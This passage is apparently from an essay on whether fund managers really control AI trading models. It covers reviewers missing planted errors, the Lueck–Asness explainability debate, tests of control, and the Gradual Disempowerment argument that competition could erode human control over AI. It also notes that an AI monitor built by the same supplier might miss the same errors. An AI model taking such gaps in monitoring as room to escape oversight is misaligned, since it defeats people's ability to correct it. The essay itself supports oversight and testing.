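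The reverse problem is a reviewer who accepts errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this directly with 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
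|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the planted errors. These reviewers could also see the evidence in each image. A portfolio manager looking at a 1.5% forecast for the pump maker has less evidence, because no image can show that the right figure was 0.3%.

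Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania during a period when a technical fault made the hotline's software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had information that did not depend on the score, because they had spoken to the callers and could look up other records.

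A fund should therefore expect more from reviewers who have information the model lacks, such as news of a merger, than from reviewers who only have a feeling about the forecast. The fund cannot easily tell from returns whether its overrides help. Suppose an override improves the return on a position by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 8%. The fund would need about 1,000 independent overrides for a t-statistic of 2, which would take about 28 years at three a month.

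Planting errors can show within weeks how well a reviewer catches faulty trades. In a rehearsal that sends no orders, a validator might plant 20 faults, such as a misplaced decimal point in a company's accounts or a price from the wrong share, in several days of proposed trades. A reviewer who catches 15 has an estimated success rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. For one who catches five, the interval runs from about 9% to 49%, so 20 faults are enough to tell these two reviewers apart. The validator should also count how many sound trades each reviewer blocks, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

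### Lueck and AQR

Experienced managers disagree about whether to hold positions they cannot explain. Martin Lueck co-founded AHL, one of the first firms to follow market trends by computer, and later Aspect Capital, which manages $9 billion. In the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*, he refused to put his name to something when he had "no idea why it took these positions". Cliff Asness, founder of the much larger quantitative manager AQR, had told the same newspaper a year earlier that his firm was "surrendering more to the machines".

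| Subject | Lueck | Asness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Wants a hypothesis for what a model is doing | Accepts some patterns that AQR's researchers cannot explain |
| Use of the technology | Language models can organise data, run tests and prepare presentations | Machine learning helps decide how much money to put into trades |
| Clients | Left AHL's owner partly to tell investors more about what drove the models | Expects explanations to be harder in a bad period, but thinks it "clearly worth it" |

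Asness had doubted that machine learning would make much difference to AQR, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). Seven years later, machine learning supplied about a fifth of the trading signals in the firm's flagship multi-strategy fund, and AQR was raising outside money for two machine-learning strategies. Machine learning's share of the fund's risk could be higher or lower than a fifth, depending on how much weight each signal gets. A client who wanted to know how much of the fund nobody could explain would have to ask for that share of risk.

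Lueck's standard is also less strict than it sounds. Trend followers hypothesize that investors herd into and out of markets, which keeps prices moving in the same direction for a while. That explains why a type of trade might make money, but not why the model bought copper on a given Tuesday, although with a simple trend rule someone could work that out from the prices. CFA Institute draws the same distinction when it warns allocators about managers who answer a question about one trade by describing their research process. Such a description can be entirely accurate without explaining the trade.

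*The AI Explainability Debate* (2026), from Axyon AI, which sells forecasting models to investors, replies that SHAP values solve the problem Lueck describes, and compares them to an itemised receipt for each forecast. Such a receipt can be useful, but it does not contain a hypothesis. It might credit 1.2 points of the pump maker's forecast to trading volume without explaining why rising volume should lead to higher returns. Asness's researchers could presumably calculate SHAP values for their models and still be unable to explain some of the patterns.

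The disagreement is about whether evidence can replace a hypothesis. The best of many backtests can look good by luck, and a hypothesis gives a manager some protection against this. It also helps the manager decide when to stop using a strategy. If trend following depends on herding and investors stop herding, the manager knows why the strategy is losing money. But people are good at inventing hypotheses after they find a pattern, and a manager who refuses every unexplained pattern gives up some real ones.

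Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading* reports Lueck's view that understanding what drives returns matters most during market stress. Asness, on the other side of the debate, has said the change was easier because it came during a very good period for AQR. The firm's multi-strategy fund reportedly returned 19.4% in 2025. Clients rarely demand explanations in such a good year, so AQR's experience has not yet shown whether they will accept unexplained positions during a long period of losses.

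### Four checks of real control

To assess whether a senior manager controls a model, a firm, a client or a regulator can check whether that person can foresee what the model will do, refuse to follow it, act in time and bear the consequences of refusing. The manager's job title and signature are not evidence of control.

A senior manager should be able to predict how the portfolio as a whole would react to important events, but can't be expected to foresee every trade. Before a rehearsal, a validator could ask the director of the pump maker's fund what would happen if recent winners fell 10% behind the market, if one supplier's volume data stopped arriving, or if volatility doubled. The director writes down which exposures would grow and roughly how much the fund would trade and lose. The validator then runs the model. If the director expected the fund to sell a tenth of its holdings and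 it sells half, the director approved something different from what the firm is running.

This check also answers part of Matthias's argument. He is right that nobody can predict each decision of a complex model, but a director who can predict the model's exposures and likely losses has agreed to something definite. Signing the approval form does not amount to such agreement if the director gets most of the check's questions wrong.

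A director needs to be able to reject a new version of the model in practice as well as on paper. A director with the formal authority to do so may have a bonus that rises with the fund's profits, or have nobody who could run the fund without the new version. As with validators, the best evidence is a past refusal. Without one, the firm can look at what refusing would involve. A fund that keeps last month's version ready to run can easily reject this month's. If the only alternative is to sell everything, the director will almost always approve.

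The time a trader has to review each order is easier to measure. Suppose the model finishes its calculations at seven in the morning and the market opens at eight. A trader who has to approve 600 orders gets six seconds for each, which is too short to think about any of them. The firm could instead let small orders through automatically and send the trader only those that are above a certain size or fail an automatic test. With 20 orders, the trader would have three minutes for each.

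A firm can run these three checks on itself and carry out most of the remedies. How much it loses by refusing also depends on other firms.

### Whether a manager can afford to refuse

Suppose an unexplained model would add one percentage point a year to a fund's return, but has a 5% chance each year of a fault that loses 25%. The fault costs 1.25 points a year on average, more than the model adds, so a manager who refuses the model is serving clients well. But the chance that no fault occurs in five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If none does, the manager will be about five points behind competitors who used the model, and clients may leave long before the risk becomes visible.

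*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar pressure across society. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, buy things and take part. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. This can happen without any single reckless step, because firms and states that insist on human decisions are slower or more expensive, so each hands over a little more. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in others. The paper argues that people could eventually lose control over their future permanently, even if no AI system sets out to take it.

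For fund management, this implies that human control could weaken even if every director were honest and competent. The first firm to drop a slow review gains a little speed, and its competitors drop theirs to keep up. After some years, a director who wanted to restore the review would be proposing to put the firm at a disadvantage to all its rivals. That director would still have a Statement of Responsibilities and could still be fined.

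Competition does not always reward firms that delegate decisions to models, and the evidence that complex models earn more after costs is mixed. Aspect still manages $9 billion under a founder who refuses positions he cannot explain, and some clients may prefer that. But a firm can feel pressure to copy its competitors even when they are ahead by luck, because clients have no quick way to tell luck from skill.

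Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people, but a fund needs clients because they pay its fees. As long as people own the money and can move it, they keep some control over those who invest it. This is a reasonable objection to treating fund management as a typical case of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. It is less reassuring if pension schemes and advisers also use AI to choose managers, since a model would then make the decision to withdraw and a person would only sign it.

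Better AI could help people supervise AI. A system that checks every order, tests every explanation and describes the results in plain English could give a director more control than any director has today. The firm would need to test the supervising system as carefully as the one it supervises, and it could test both by planting errors. If the two systems came from the same supplier or learned from the same data, they might miss the same errors, so it would not be enough to show that the supervising system catches ordinary ones.

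Regulators can also change the consequences of refusing, because no firm loses business to competitors by keeping a working review if every firm has to keep one. In the review for the FCA, Mills makes this argument for personal liability. In a technological arms race, a firm might treat fines as one more cost of growth, but an individual who could lose their career is harder to persuade. The review describes the regime as a possible "important mitigant" against a strategy of growth at all costs.

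Personal liability works only where the regulator has authority. A British director competes with firms in New York and Singapore, whose staff do not face the same regime, and a client can move money between them in days. Liability also gives directors a reason to collect documents that would protect them in an investigation, which is not the same as keeping control. The FCA could check whether a director has kept control by asking them to take the first three checks in person, using the model that ran that morning.
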